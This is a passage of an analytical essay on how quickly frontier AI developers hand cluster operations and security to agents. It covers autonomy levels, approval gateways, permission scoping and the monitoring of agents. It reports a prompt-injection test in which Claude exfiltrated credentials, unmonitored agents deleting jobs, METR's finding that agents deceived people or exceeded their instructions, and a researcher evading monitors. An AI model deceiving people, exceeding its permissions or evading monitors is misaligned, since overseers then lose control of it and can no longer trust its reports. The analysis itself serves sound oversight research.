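But agents also create work for the same specialists. In *Claude on call*, the engineer who built Anthropic's incident agent describes a 617-line set of instructions for investigating a single class of bug. He produced it by working through a real incident with Claude, and it records every step he usually takes. Someone with his knowledge also has to decide when the agent is wrong. A company with few experts can use agents to apply their knowledge more widely, but it also has few people who can judge whether an agent deserves more authority. Shortages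 of experts therefore speed up the adoption of assistants at L1 but could delay the move to L3, unless managers under pressure skip that evaluation.

### Rivals and attackers

If one developer lets agents run its clusters and another makes them wait for people, the first should move faster. *When AI builds itself* cites Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose operations take up 10 percent of a research project's time. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 19 percent of its original time, so it runs about five times faster instead of ten. Operations now take up more than half of the remaining time. A company that used to ignore the small delay from operations will now want to remove it, and a rival that also automates operations could work about twice as fast.

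In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fault in the job scheduler could idle 200,000 agents that think at 30 times human speed. An hour spent waiting for someone to approve the repair would then lose 6 million hours of work. Few managers would accept such a loss many times a week.

Competition has already influenced safety policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it manages the dangers of increasingly capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic later argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

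The policy change is only indirect evidence about operations. Pausing development could delay a company by months, whereas having an engineer approve a cluster repair usually takes minutes or hours, so a company could refuse to pause and still require approval for repairs. Developers also did pause some work after the security incidents of 2026, despite the competition. Delegating too early can also waste time, because a developer whose agents regularly caused outages like OpenAI's in December 2024 would lose much of what it had gained.

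Attackers create a different kind of time pressure. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws in important software. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in cyber defense has shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. If attackers have comparable models, they can find the same flaws and exploit them until they are patched. A company whose agents find a flaw at midnight but must wait until morning for permission to fix it gives attackers several more hours to do so.

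How much authority this justifies depends on how long attacks take compared with approvals. The theft in *AI 2027* lasts just under two hours, so an on-call engineer who responds within 15 minutes could stop most of it. An attack that took five minutes would be over before the engineer responded. For attacks that fast, a developer could authorize a narrow response in advance, such as suspending one account or disconnecting one machine. This is L3 autonomy with a small blast radius, since a false alarm would lock out one employee for a while. The agent wouldn't need the authority to rewrite access rules or patch systems without restriction.

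Wider permissions would also make the defending agent a more valuable target. Clinton lists compromised agents among the threats Anthropic designs against. These include agents misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agent that investigates intrusions has to read logs, emails and files that the intruder may have written. Anthropic's incident agent can read production logs, write documents and post messages in company channels, but is not permitted to deploy a fix.

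## The case for a slow handover

Some people expect limits on agents, such as letting them diagnose a fault but not deploy the fix, to last for years even as agents improve, though those who expect a fast handover see these limits as temporary. People who expect a slow handover argue that a mistake in production or security does far more damage than a slow fix, and that someone has to be accountable for it. They add that agents lack the unwritten knowledge that operations depend on, and that companies change procedures more slowly than tools improve.

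Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known general version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, grants that AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake. It is less clear how much of this applies to a company that builds AI.

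### The price of one bad action

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think a major reason is that tests often miss the ways complex models fail. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Similarly, an operations agent tested on old incidents could look better than it is if the records include notes that engineers added after they found the cause.

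Production mistakes can be extremely expensive. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital updated only some of its servers, so old and new code ran side by side, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). No AI agent was involved, so the case doesn't show that people are safer than AI agents. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so the case also shows that a slow response can be ruinous. The argument from unequal costs therefore justifies caution about changing a system much better than it justifies caution about stopping one.

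Suppose an agent saves half an hour on each incident, which is worth $5,000 to the company, but could make a $460 million mistake that an engineer would never make. The agent is worth using only if it makes that mistake in fewer than one in 92,000 incidents. To be 95 percent confident of this from experience alone, the company would need to see about 276,000 incidents without the mistake, which would take 230 years at 100 incidents a month. But if the company restricts the agent so that its worst mistake costs $1 million, the threshold becomes one in 200, and six months without the mistake, or 600 incidents, would be enough. The gap between small savings and large possible losses is therefore a very strong argument against broad authority for an agent, but a fairly weak one against narrow authority.

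Companies already accept slower work to avoid expensive mistakes. Shlegeris has argued that AI workers will need the wide-ranging access that employees have to do their jobs. One reader replied that human developers would also ship features faster with root access to the production servers and the ability to change the whole database, but most software companies don't allow it. By default, then, a company might let a coding agent test changes in an isolated environment and propose them, but not release them. Another point from the same discussion is that a company can fire one bad developer out of 100, whereas 100 agents running on the same model share its faults.

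But somebody at each of those companies has production rights. The reply is a good reason to expect that coding agents won't get them, but a weaker reason to expect the same of an agent that takes over the work of the people who administer production.

### Someone to answer for it

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and being accountable for the result. They think AI has greatly compressed the building and left the other two parts largely unchanged. They cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. If this pattern held at frontier developers, the extra code would put much less pressure on operations than the volume argument suggests,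 because it's mostly released code that breaks production. Anthropic's twelvefold rise in merged changes makes it doubtful that the pattern holds there, although merging a change isn't the same as releasing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect an engineer's job to become more like a crane operator's, with the machine doing the heavy lifting under a person's control. They say stories of agents deleting production databases go viral because most teams are not that careless. They also argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, even if AI becomes reliable enough to work without human involvement.

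Executives have personal reasons to be cautious. DNV's *From firefighting to foresight* explains that the European Union's NIS2 directive makes executives directly accountable for cybersecurity risk at organizations that run digital and critical infrastructure. Patch Day Alert's *The feedback loop is broken* reports that a US appeals court in 2025 upheld the conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, who had received three years' probation. Sullivan's offense was covering up a breach, though, so an executive who let an agent run security and honestly reported its failures would not be committing the same offense.

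Accountability also doesn't require a person to approve every action. A head of operations already answers for what the night shift does while she sleeps. *AI as Normal Technology* calls case-by-case approval an extreme form of oversight that tends to become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. It favors audits, monitoring, and automatic stops when a system crosses a safety limit. A company could adopt all of these and still let agents work at L3, so the need for accountability mainly slows the move to L4 and the transfer of control over permissions.

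### What nobody wrote down

Much of an organization's knowledge is in its employees' heads. An engineer may know that one alarm is harmless during the weekly backup, or that restarting a certain server will break another team's work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI products will have to learn such things separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organization, because nobody has written them down in a form a model could learn from. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because safety concerns limited how quickly they could gain experience on real roads.

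Engineers often don't know what they are running. High Scalability attributes Knight Capital's loss to an incomplete understanding of which code was live. In a dataset of conversations between open-source developers and coding agents that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, developers asked for help understanding existing code 19 percent of the time and for new code 13 percent of the time. These developers chose to share their logs and may not be typical, but the figures suggest that agents can help recover missing knowledge, though the lack of it also hinders them.

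The argument is strongest for old systems whose builders have left. Frontier developers have fewer of those, and they can write down what their experts know, as the engineer behind Anthropic's incident agent did for one class of bug. These developers also replace systems quickly. Few employees will ever know a system like Scion, which Claude mostly wrote, as well as a veteran engineer knows a bank's mainframe. That gives the company one less reason to wait for its employees, but it also makes their approval a weaker safeguard.

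### Boards, audits and contracts

A bank may require an engineer who wants to change production to tell a change-approval board what the change is, what its risks are and how it could be reversed. If the board meets once a week, a fix that an agent writes in ten minutes will wait three and a half days on average. The bank could let agents skip the board, but risk managers, auditors and perhaps a regulator would have to agree first. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, published a column arguing that most organizations are years away from being able to say what their agents can do.

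Boards that review production changes may protect less than they seem to. High Scalability compares them to a gate on a stream that feeds a lake, which doesn't monitor the lake. A board never sees a change that someone makes to production undetected. A frontier developer that relies on testing and monitoring instead could therefore give up its board, or never create one, without being reckless.

Outside obligations are harder to drop. Before they buy, large customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls over security and related matters. The more demanding version covers several months, and the auditor samples changes from that period to see whether the company followed its own rules. The criteria call for the company to approve changes but let it decide how. A developer could therefore replace a human approver with an AI one if it persuaded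 the auditor that the new control works. An auditor might accept evidence such as Anthropic's logs of automated approvals.

AI developers typically promise in customer contracts to provide a level of service, security measures and notice of a breach. They can keep most of these promises whether a person or an agent restarts a server. Some customers ask for more. OpenAI, for example, requires its own suppliers to restrict administrator accounts, and a bank or government that buys from OpenAI could demand similar limits on agents. Cloud providers hold customers responsible for what happens in their accounts and can suspend customers that attack others. Insurers usually ask about access controls before they offer cover, and a false answer can void the policy.

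| Constraint | Who must agree to change it | Could a frontier developer waive it in a week? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal change approval | Its own managers | Yes |
| SOC 2 controls | Its managers, then an auditor | It can change a control, but proving that the new one works takes months |
| Customer contracts | Each customer | No, but many leave the method open |
| Cloud provider's terms | The provider | No |
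| Insurance conditions | The insurer | Only by going without cover |
| Legal liability | Courts and lawmakers | No |

The constraints that a developer can't waive mostly penalize bad results and include few rules about who does the work. They also apply most clearly to systems that serve customers. A research cluster that holds no customer data may fall outside the audit and most of the contracts, and developers have the most to gain from speed there.

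Liability is less settled. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and ask policymakers to make this clear. Two senators have introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act, according to *Profitable Panic* (2026), a blog post on that year's incidents. Clear liability would make developers more careful with agents that could attack outsiders. It would matter less for an agent that wrecks its developer's own training run, because the developer already bears that loss.

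### Whether the argument covers AI companies

Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* (2025), that people focus too much on AI companies and that he was talking about "all the other companies" that will use AI. But the guide he and Kapoor published that year extends part of the argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own better successors. They write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so better technical design can't remove them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise argues that developers can't get around most of these bottlenecks by using their models internally. Narayanan and Kapoor admit, however, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

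The incidents of 2026 led them to revise their view of the developers. They now say they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. They think either known techniques for controlling agents or existing norms of organizational governance would have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. They want governance standards to move AI companies away from a "move fast and break things" attitude.

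This is a serious concession, because *AI as Normal Technology* had argued that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. Organizational inertia helps enforce that rule at a bank, where the controls already exist and removing them takes effort. At a company that never adopted the controls, adding them takes effort, so inertia works against the rule. However, the attack happened during an evaluation, so it's evidence of how careful OpenAI was with agents in general. It doesn't show that OpenAI had let agents run its clusters.

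### Young companies with close rivals

Frontier developers are also younger than banks and use AI differently. They build many of their own tools and are the first to use their own models, so they don't have to wait for a vendor. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the leading American developers have begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering operations. Neither claim covers how much authority the agents have over production, but both describe companies that change how they work within months.

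In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Mounk raises a related objection with Narayanan. He says existing companies want somebody to fire after a terrible outage and find it hard to reorganize, but a company built around AI from the start might need much less human judgment. Frontier developers are probably the closest to such a company today.

Competition could also change how developers weigh mistakes. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise, which took more risks, lost its license and then shut down. They believe safety helped cause these results. But Cruise needed a license that a regulator could take away, and developers don't need one to run a training cluster. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that markets punish harm poorly when it's hard to trace, as with social media. A stolen model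 or a quietly weakened access rule may be harder to trace than an outage.

OpenAI's behavior in 2026 fits the cases for both a slow and a fast handover. It lost time by pausing training of its most advanced models after its agents caused security incidents. But *Profitable Panic* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review the company would not "take ourselves far off the frontier".

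If a developer believes a rival is months ahead, the half hour an agent saves might be worth $500,000 instead of $5,000. The agent could then make the $460 million mistake as often as once in 920 incidents and still be worth using. Proving that it meets even this standard would take more than two years at 100 incidents a month, so a company in a hurry would have to skip the proof or restrict the agent. If restrictions limited the worst mistake to $1 million, the agent would pay for itself even if it made that mistake in every third incident.

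## The case for handing over the work but not the permissions

A third view of the handover centers on limiting the damage an agent can do. On this view, AI will soon do most of the work of running clusters and security, but people will keep the power to approve risky actions and change permissions. The fullest statement of this view is the white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, which Google announced on May 28, 2026. The paper is about the systems behind services such as Search and YouTube, so it is only indirect evidence about the clusters where Google DeepMind trains its models.

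### From an alert to a repair

Suppose a faulty release slows a Google service in one location. The alert goes to AI Operator, an agent that Google built as a first responder. AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel and tests possible causes, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents. The on-call engineer can read its reasoning and redirect it. AI Operator then picks a repair, such as "draining" the location, which means sending users' requests elsewhere.

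AI Operator can't carry out the repair itself. It has to send a request to a separate gateway called Actus, which keeps a list of the tools agents may use. Actus fills in missing details and turns the request into a specific plan. A dry run then predicts the plan's effects without changing anything. Actus also confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action under way.

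The risk score depends on current conditions, including other incidents, releases in progress and the time of day. Draining traffic from a location may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the region's busiest hour, when neighboring locations have little room for more. Google's safeguards therefore check for spare capacity and limit the rate of such actions across the company, whether a person or an agent makes the request.

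AI Operator can ask to act at L3, which means without approval. If Actus then finds a high risk or something abnormal in production, it lowers the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Otherwise the repair goes ahead. Actus checks whether the repair worked, and AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, AI Operator investigates again and works out a new plan. Google's definition of L4 includes these retries, though each new attempt still has to go through Actus. When AI Operator can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it passes its notes to an engineer.

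Google's "Red Button" is an emergency control that lets engineers revoke every agent's L3 permissions, pause all agent actions in progress, and block new ones.

At the time of the paper, AI Operator worked at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It had run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how many it repaired without approval.

Google's rules also forbid agents from using their developers' standing credentials, because a single bad prompt could then bring down services worldwide. Instead, each agent has its own identity and gets access only when needed. The separate identity lets Google reserve some actions for people and trace every other action to the agent that took it.

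Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that this design will keep working however quickly models improve, since a more capable agent still faces the same checks. But Actus is software too, and an agent that helped write it could loosen its own limits. The paper does require strict isolation between the agent that writes code and the agent that tests or reviews it, and it calls for engineers to approve the design first. So the argument holds only if people protect the gateway's code at least as carefully as production.

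### How an agent moves up a level

Under Google's "progressive authorization", an agent starts at L2. It can move up only for specific, well-defined situations, and only after it has built a sustained and statistically significant record of choosing the right repair.

Google tests its agents every night against recent incidents, using correct answers that its engineers supply as part of their normal work. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests a description of what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. An agent that answers "roll back" gets no credit unless it also names the exact program and version. A language model separately grades the agent's reasoning.

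The paper doesn't give the success rate agents must reach. If Google wanted 95 percent confidence that an agent picks the right repair at least 99 times in 100, about 300 incidents without an error would be enough. The agent could qualify in a month for a type of incident that happens ten times a day, but it would need more than 12 years for one that happens twice a month. An agent could therefore stay at L2 for rare failures long after it became very good at handling them.

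Matt Zelesko, who leads SRE at Google, describes a stricter practice in *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*. He wants agents to investigate as widely as possible, because investigating doesn't change anything in production. For repairs, he says "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point", and Google allows agents only a few types of action. The L3 repairs in the white paper are probably a small exception.

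Zelesko also says the focus on work that leaves production unchanged is for "a period of time", and expects engineers to be on call much less in the future. In Google's walkthrough of an incident, an engineer approves each repair, but Google also expects this to change as confidence in the agents grows. It is firmer that people should build the gateway, choose its tools and keep the power to revoke autonomy.

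This division could also handle a large increase in work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incidents a month. Agents repair 900 routine ones at L3, and engineers spend ten minutes approving each of the 100 risky repairs, or about 17 hours a month. If both types of incident increase eightfold, the approvals take about 133 hours, which is still less than one full-time job. If engineers had to approve all 8,000 repairs, the work would fill more than eight full-time jobs. The volume argument for a fast handover therefore supports automating routine approvals but gives little reason to automate the risky ones.

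### Insiders and outsiders

The main objection is that agents may need much wider permissions than a design like Google's allows. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris contrasts two ways companies protect themselves. Against outsiders, such as Facebook's users, they rely on fixed limits that software enforces without human judgment. For example, nothing a user types into a post should reveal a stranger's private messages.

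Facebook's engineers are insiders who may need direct access to machines that hold users' data, and the code they write could contain something harmful. Fixed limits alone can't protect a company from insiders, so it has colleagues review their code and approve their most sensitive commands. These checks take a lot of human work.

Shlegeris reports that security staff at AI companies often expect to treat AI workers as outsiders, who would work through a small, carefully locked-down set of systems. He isn't sure, but he guesses that agents doing the job of an engineer or researcher will need an insider's broad access. They would then be hard to secure for two reasons, because they would have broad access, as employees do, and would outnumber the people checking them, as users do.

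His report rests on conversations, and he doesn't say how many. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* supports part of it, reporting that most security practitioners aren't thinking about AI and most AI experts aren't thinking about insider risk. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, notes that its definition of an insider also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". That makes the comparison reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much access an agent needs.

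A former systems administrator, commenting on Shlegeris's essay, replied that companies already limit what their insiders can access. In a large company, the administrators of most systems may have no access to the logs that record their actions or to the system that grants permissions. The commenter also suggested separating the machines that run a model from the tools it uses. An agent could then administer many servers without being able to change its own permissions or interfere with the hardware it runs on.

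Shlegeris himself describes a middle approach, in which companies build safe administrative tools so that engineers can usually do their jobs through prepared actions instead of running whatever they like. Actus applies the same idea to agents. The dispute therefore depends on how much operations work can be done through prepared actions.

A short list of tools can easily cover restarting a program, draining traffic from a location and reversing a release. It is much less suited to recovering from an outage like OpenAI's in December 2024, which required several emergency measures at once. An agent with only those tools would have had to call a person. A company could add tools after each such incident, but after enough additions its agents would have nearly an insider's access. Investigation is also hard to confine, because an agent looking for an unknown fault needs to read widely, and some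 of what it reads may be secret.

### Narrow roles and permissions for each task

One reply to Shlegeris is to divide the work among agents with different permissions, so that no single agent would need an insider's full access. Some would write code and test it in an isolated environment, others would review and merge it, and others would decide who gets sensitive data.

The commenter who described this arrangement doubted that companies would choose it, because one agent doing the whole job would be cheaper and probably work better. Another commenter replied that companies already separate writing code from reviewing it, despite similar temptations. But this works partly because the people have different interests, which several copies of one model might not have.

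A company could also grant an AI agent permissions for each task and withdraw them afterwards. One commenter said a person would quit a job that meant repeating a step 1,000 times and asking permission each time. An agent can do this with little delay.

Noyan (2026) makes the same argument and tests it in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Companies settled for role-based permissions because they couldn't adjust each employee's access for every task, but an agent's tasks arrive as text that software can read. Noyan's system starts with a fixed limit for each role. A small language model then reads the task and predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires.

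Noyan tested this on tasks from a fictional company with six departments, and measured how much exposure each method removed compared with granting all 15 permissions, giving dangerous permissions more weight. Role limits alone removed 28 percent, and adding the predictions for each task raised this to 84 percent. But the predictions withheld at least one needed permission in 21 percent of tasks, and the 84 percent includes the exposure removed by these mistakes. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should block fewer than 10 percent of tasks.

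Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, blocked only 11 percent of tasks but granted unnecessary permissions on 42 percent, compared with 23 percent for the small model. Either model could also grant too much if an attacker tampered with a task's description. The method looks promising, but the results come from one independent researcher and only 100 test tasks, so they don't show that it would work on a live cluster.

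People also have to spend time answering agents' requests, even if the agents can wait. If agents do 10,000 tasks a day and lack a permission they need for 21 percent of them, people will get 2,100 requests a day. At a minute each, answering them would take 35 hours, or more than four people's working time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests reducing this load by giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo and temporary access to sensitive systems, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that passes part of its task to another agent could pass on only the permissions that part requires.

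*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends limiting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorization for anything more. Existing software doesn't fully support this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that systems lack a common way to express the purpose a person has approved, so a server can't easily check whether a request serves that purpose.

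The limits on an agent's permissions need to come from something the agent doesn't control, rather than from its own choices. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30 percent of cases.

### How to test the view

The middle view combines the fast view's prediction that agents will soon carry out most repairs with the slow view's prediction that people will keep control of permissions. The table gives an interpretation of what each view implies for a frontier developer over the next few years.

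| Question | Fast handover | Slow handover | Work without permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out routine repairs? | AI | Mostly people | AI |
| Who approves risky repairs? | Increasingly AI | People | People |
| Who changes agents' permissions? | Increasingly AI | People | People |
| What happens after an agent causes a serious incident? | Agents soon regain broad permissions | People take back the work | Agents keep the work with narrower permissions |

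A developer could test these predictions by tracking the share of repairs that agents carry out and the share of permission changes that people approve. If the middle view is right, agents will come to do well over half of the repairs while the share of permission changes that people approve stays close to 100 percent. If that share also drops within a year or so, the fast view is closer to the truth. The slow view is closer if agents' share of repairs stays low even as they become more reliable.

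Under Google's approach, agents should get L3 autonomy for one type of repair at a time, starting with common incidents that have a small blast radius. A developer that moved its agents to L3 for all operations at once, perhaps because a new model had done well on a benchmark, would be following the fast path.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a rival proposal from Boris Tane, an engineer who wants agents to fix whatever they can and page a person only for something truly novel. Under his proposal, whether a person gets involved depends on what the agent can fix, whereas Actus can require approval even for a familiar repair if conditions are risky. Tane predicts that "most teams won't do this", and he has little reason to exaggerate the resistance because he has started a company based on the idea.

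Anthropic's practice gives the middle view mixed support. Its customer guidance *ci cd integration and deployment* lets an agent release and reverse changes with limited credentials, inside gates that the customer defines. Anthropic's own incident agent works within tighter limits, through a separate service account that an administrator set up. But according to Anthropic, the engineer who built it has also made an agent that runs with his own permissions. That agent helps release new features, automatically increasing or reducing their use as it watches for problems.

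Google's rules would forbid that shortcut. If such shortcuts became common, agents could end up with much of an insider's access without any manager having decided to give it.

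## How much frontier developers had handed over by late 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic and Google both had agents that investigated failures and took some low-risk actions without asking anyone. Google has its own autonomy scale and rates its AI Operator on it. Anthropic's public accounts describe individual tools and mishaps without using a scale, so readers have to infer each agent's level of autonomy from what it does. There is less public evidence about security work than about infrastructure work.

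### Anthropic's on-call agent

Anthropic's on-call agent responds to failures in the company's automated builds and tests. When Anthropic described it, the agent had been the first responder for several months and had written the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the root cause within four minutes.

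An administrator gave the agent its own service account, an identity for a program rather than a person, and the monitoring tools that the team's engineers use. When an incident opens, a coordinating agent sends other agents to search the logs, the code, the state of the cluster and the company's chat channels in parallel, then combines what they find. It starts by reading a log of past incidents and their causes, which Claude updates by itself. In one entry, Claude noted that the engineer who built the agent had assumed something from a configuration file before checking the data.

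At 10 p.m. one night, a colleague told that engineer that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when a feature flag was switched on that morning, and said the flag was safe to switch off. The colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The engineer says this kind of problem used to take him an hour or so. This is L1 work, because a person made the decision and carried it out.

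Larger repairs also stay at L1. The agent tells engineers which part of a cluster to take out of service, or how to add capacity when demand surges. Engineers still merge and deploy the code fixes it proposes.

Fourteen minutes isn't clearly faster than a good engineer already at a keyboard would be. OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of their December 2024 outage three minutes after the first alerts, although the cause of a failure that large may be easier to find. The agent probably saves the most time when the engineer is asleep or busy. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the first analysis is right, but acknowledges that Claude sometimes needs correcting.

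The agent has more freedom when it filters alerts. It reads every relevant alert and decides whether to page the engineer or let the problem wait until morning. The team writes the criteria, which might include paging someone if more than 2 percent of requests fail for five minutes outside a known release. Some escalations follow fixed rules instead. But when the agent decides an alert can wait, nobody approves the decision first, so the team might not discover a mistake until the next day.

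The same engineer has a separate agent that releases new features using his permissions. It works at L3, since nobody approves each step. Its blast radius should be small as long as it only changes feature flags, but its permissions could in principle let it do anything the engineer can.

### Twelve months from refusal to routine

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access had since become routine.

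This is the clearest public evidence of how fast the handover happened, because it gives both a starting point and an end point. The change took at most about a year, and possibly much less, since Anthropic doesn't say when it first granted such access or how quickly the practice spread.

Anthropic's explanation is that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while agents have become so useful that not using them would mean losing a lot. It accepts that agents can do more damage as they get more access, so it limits what they can reach by isolating their environments and restricting network traffic. The point about usefulness supports the case for a fast handover, and the limits on access are close to the view that AI should be given the work but not the permissions.

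However, "access sufficient to take down" a service is a loose description. It covers an agent that can restart the service's servers and one that can merge a bad change into its code. The agent might need a person to approve every command, or it might act alone. The service could be a minor internal website or the scheduler that assigns training jobs. Anthropic also doesn't mention letting agents change access rules or control the systems that detect intruders, the two powers that would most help a hostile AI hide. We can't estimate how long those steps would take from a single one-year interval, because the objections to them are different.

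Human approval may also have been a weaker check than it looked. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention the more requests they got. Harmless requests could explain part of that high rate, and the figure covers users in general, not operations engineers.

Anthropic reduced how often Claude Code asks for approval. It put Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach, and this cut permission requests by 84 percent. It later added a mode that approves safer actions automatically and catches about 83 percent of the cases where Claude oversteps.

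The sandbox matters most when an agent works with an employee's permissions. In February 2026, as a test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions. A request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address was hidden among ordinary setup steps. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done so too, and concludes that only limits on files and network traffic could reliably have stopped it.

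### What Anthropic's risk reports add

Anthropic also publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, which describe how its staff use the models. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had widely deployed Claude Opus 4.6 across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, "in settings both with and without human operators". Claude was therefore doing some of this work without a human operator, though the passage doesn't specify which tasks or whether any of them involved security.

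The February report describes Opus 4.6 as capable of many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not fully reliable on them, and as reliable on a much smaller set of simpler tasks. It says that if AI routinely carried out major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, serious sabotage would be "highly plausible", depending on the AI's goals and how well people monitored it. Anthropic rated the actual risk as very low, partly because it didn't believe the model had dangerous goals, so we can't infer much from the rating about how closely people supervised the work.

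Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI to "low", citing recent security incidents. Staff were making heavy use of Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding, agentic work and generating data. The agentic work could include operations, but it could equally mean research.

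According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before staff could use it widely, and first deployed it in a limited way where controls were better. The review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, but it was still more than Agent-4 gets in *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of Anthropic's code reviews, because an AI reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.8 now checks the changes.

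The August report also disclosed an incident on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents there. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without asking for permission, and no system monitored them. An agent then deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Staff noticed and shut it down.

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have decided that AI should administer this cluster. But an agent that can delete other jobs has some of an administrator's power, and these agents were using it without approval. A company can therefore be at L1 or L2 by policy while some of its agents work at L3 in practice. One accident isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

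On August 31, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Claude can also read a good deal of the company's internal material. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and codebase to check the draft of the August report for omissions and misleading claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review took 24 minutes. An auditor needs to read widely but not change anything, so this access is much less dangerous than permission to run a cluster, though it could still expose secrets.

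### METR's outside assessment

METR examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

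METR investigated whether agents could start a rogue deployment. It organized the evidence under means (whether agents would be capable of harmful actions), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). METR used benchmarks, records of real incidents, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

Agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Where progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term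 power.

The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI got past its monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This matters because the best models still had to reason in readable text to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read their plans.

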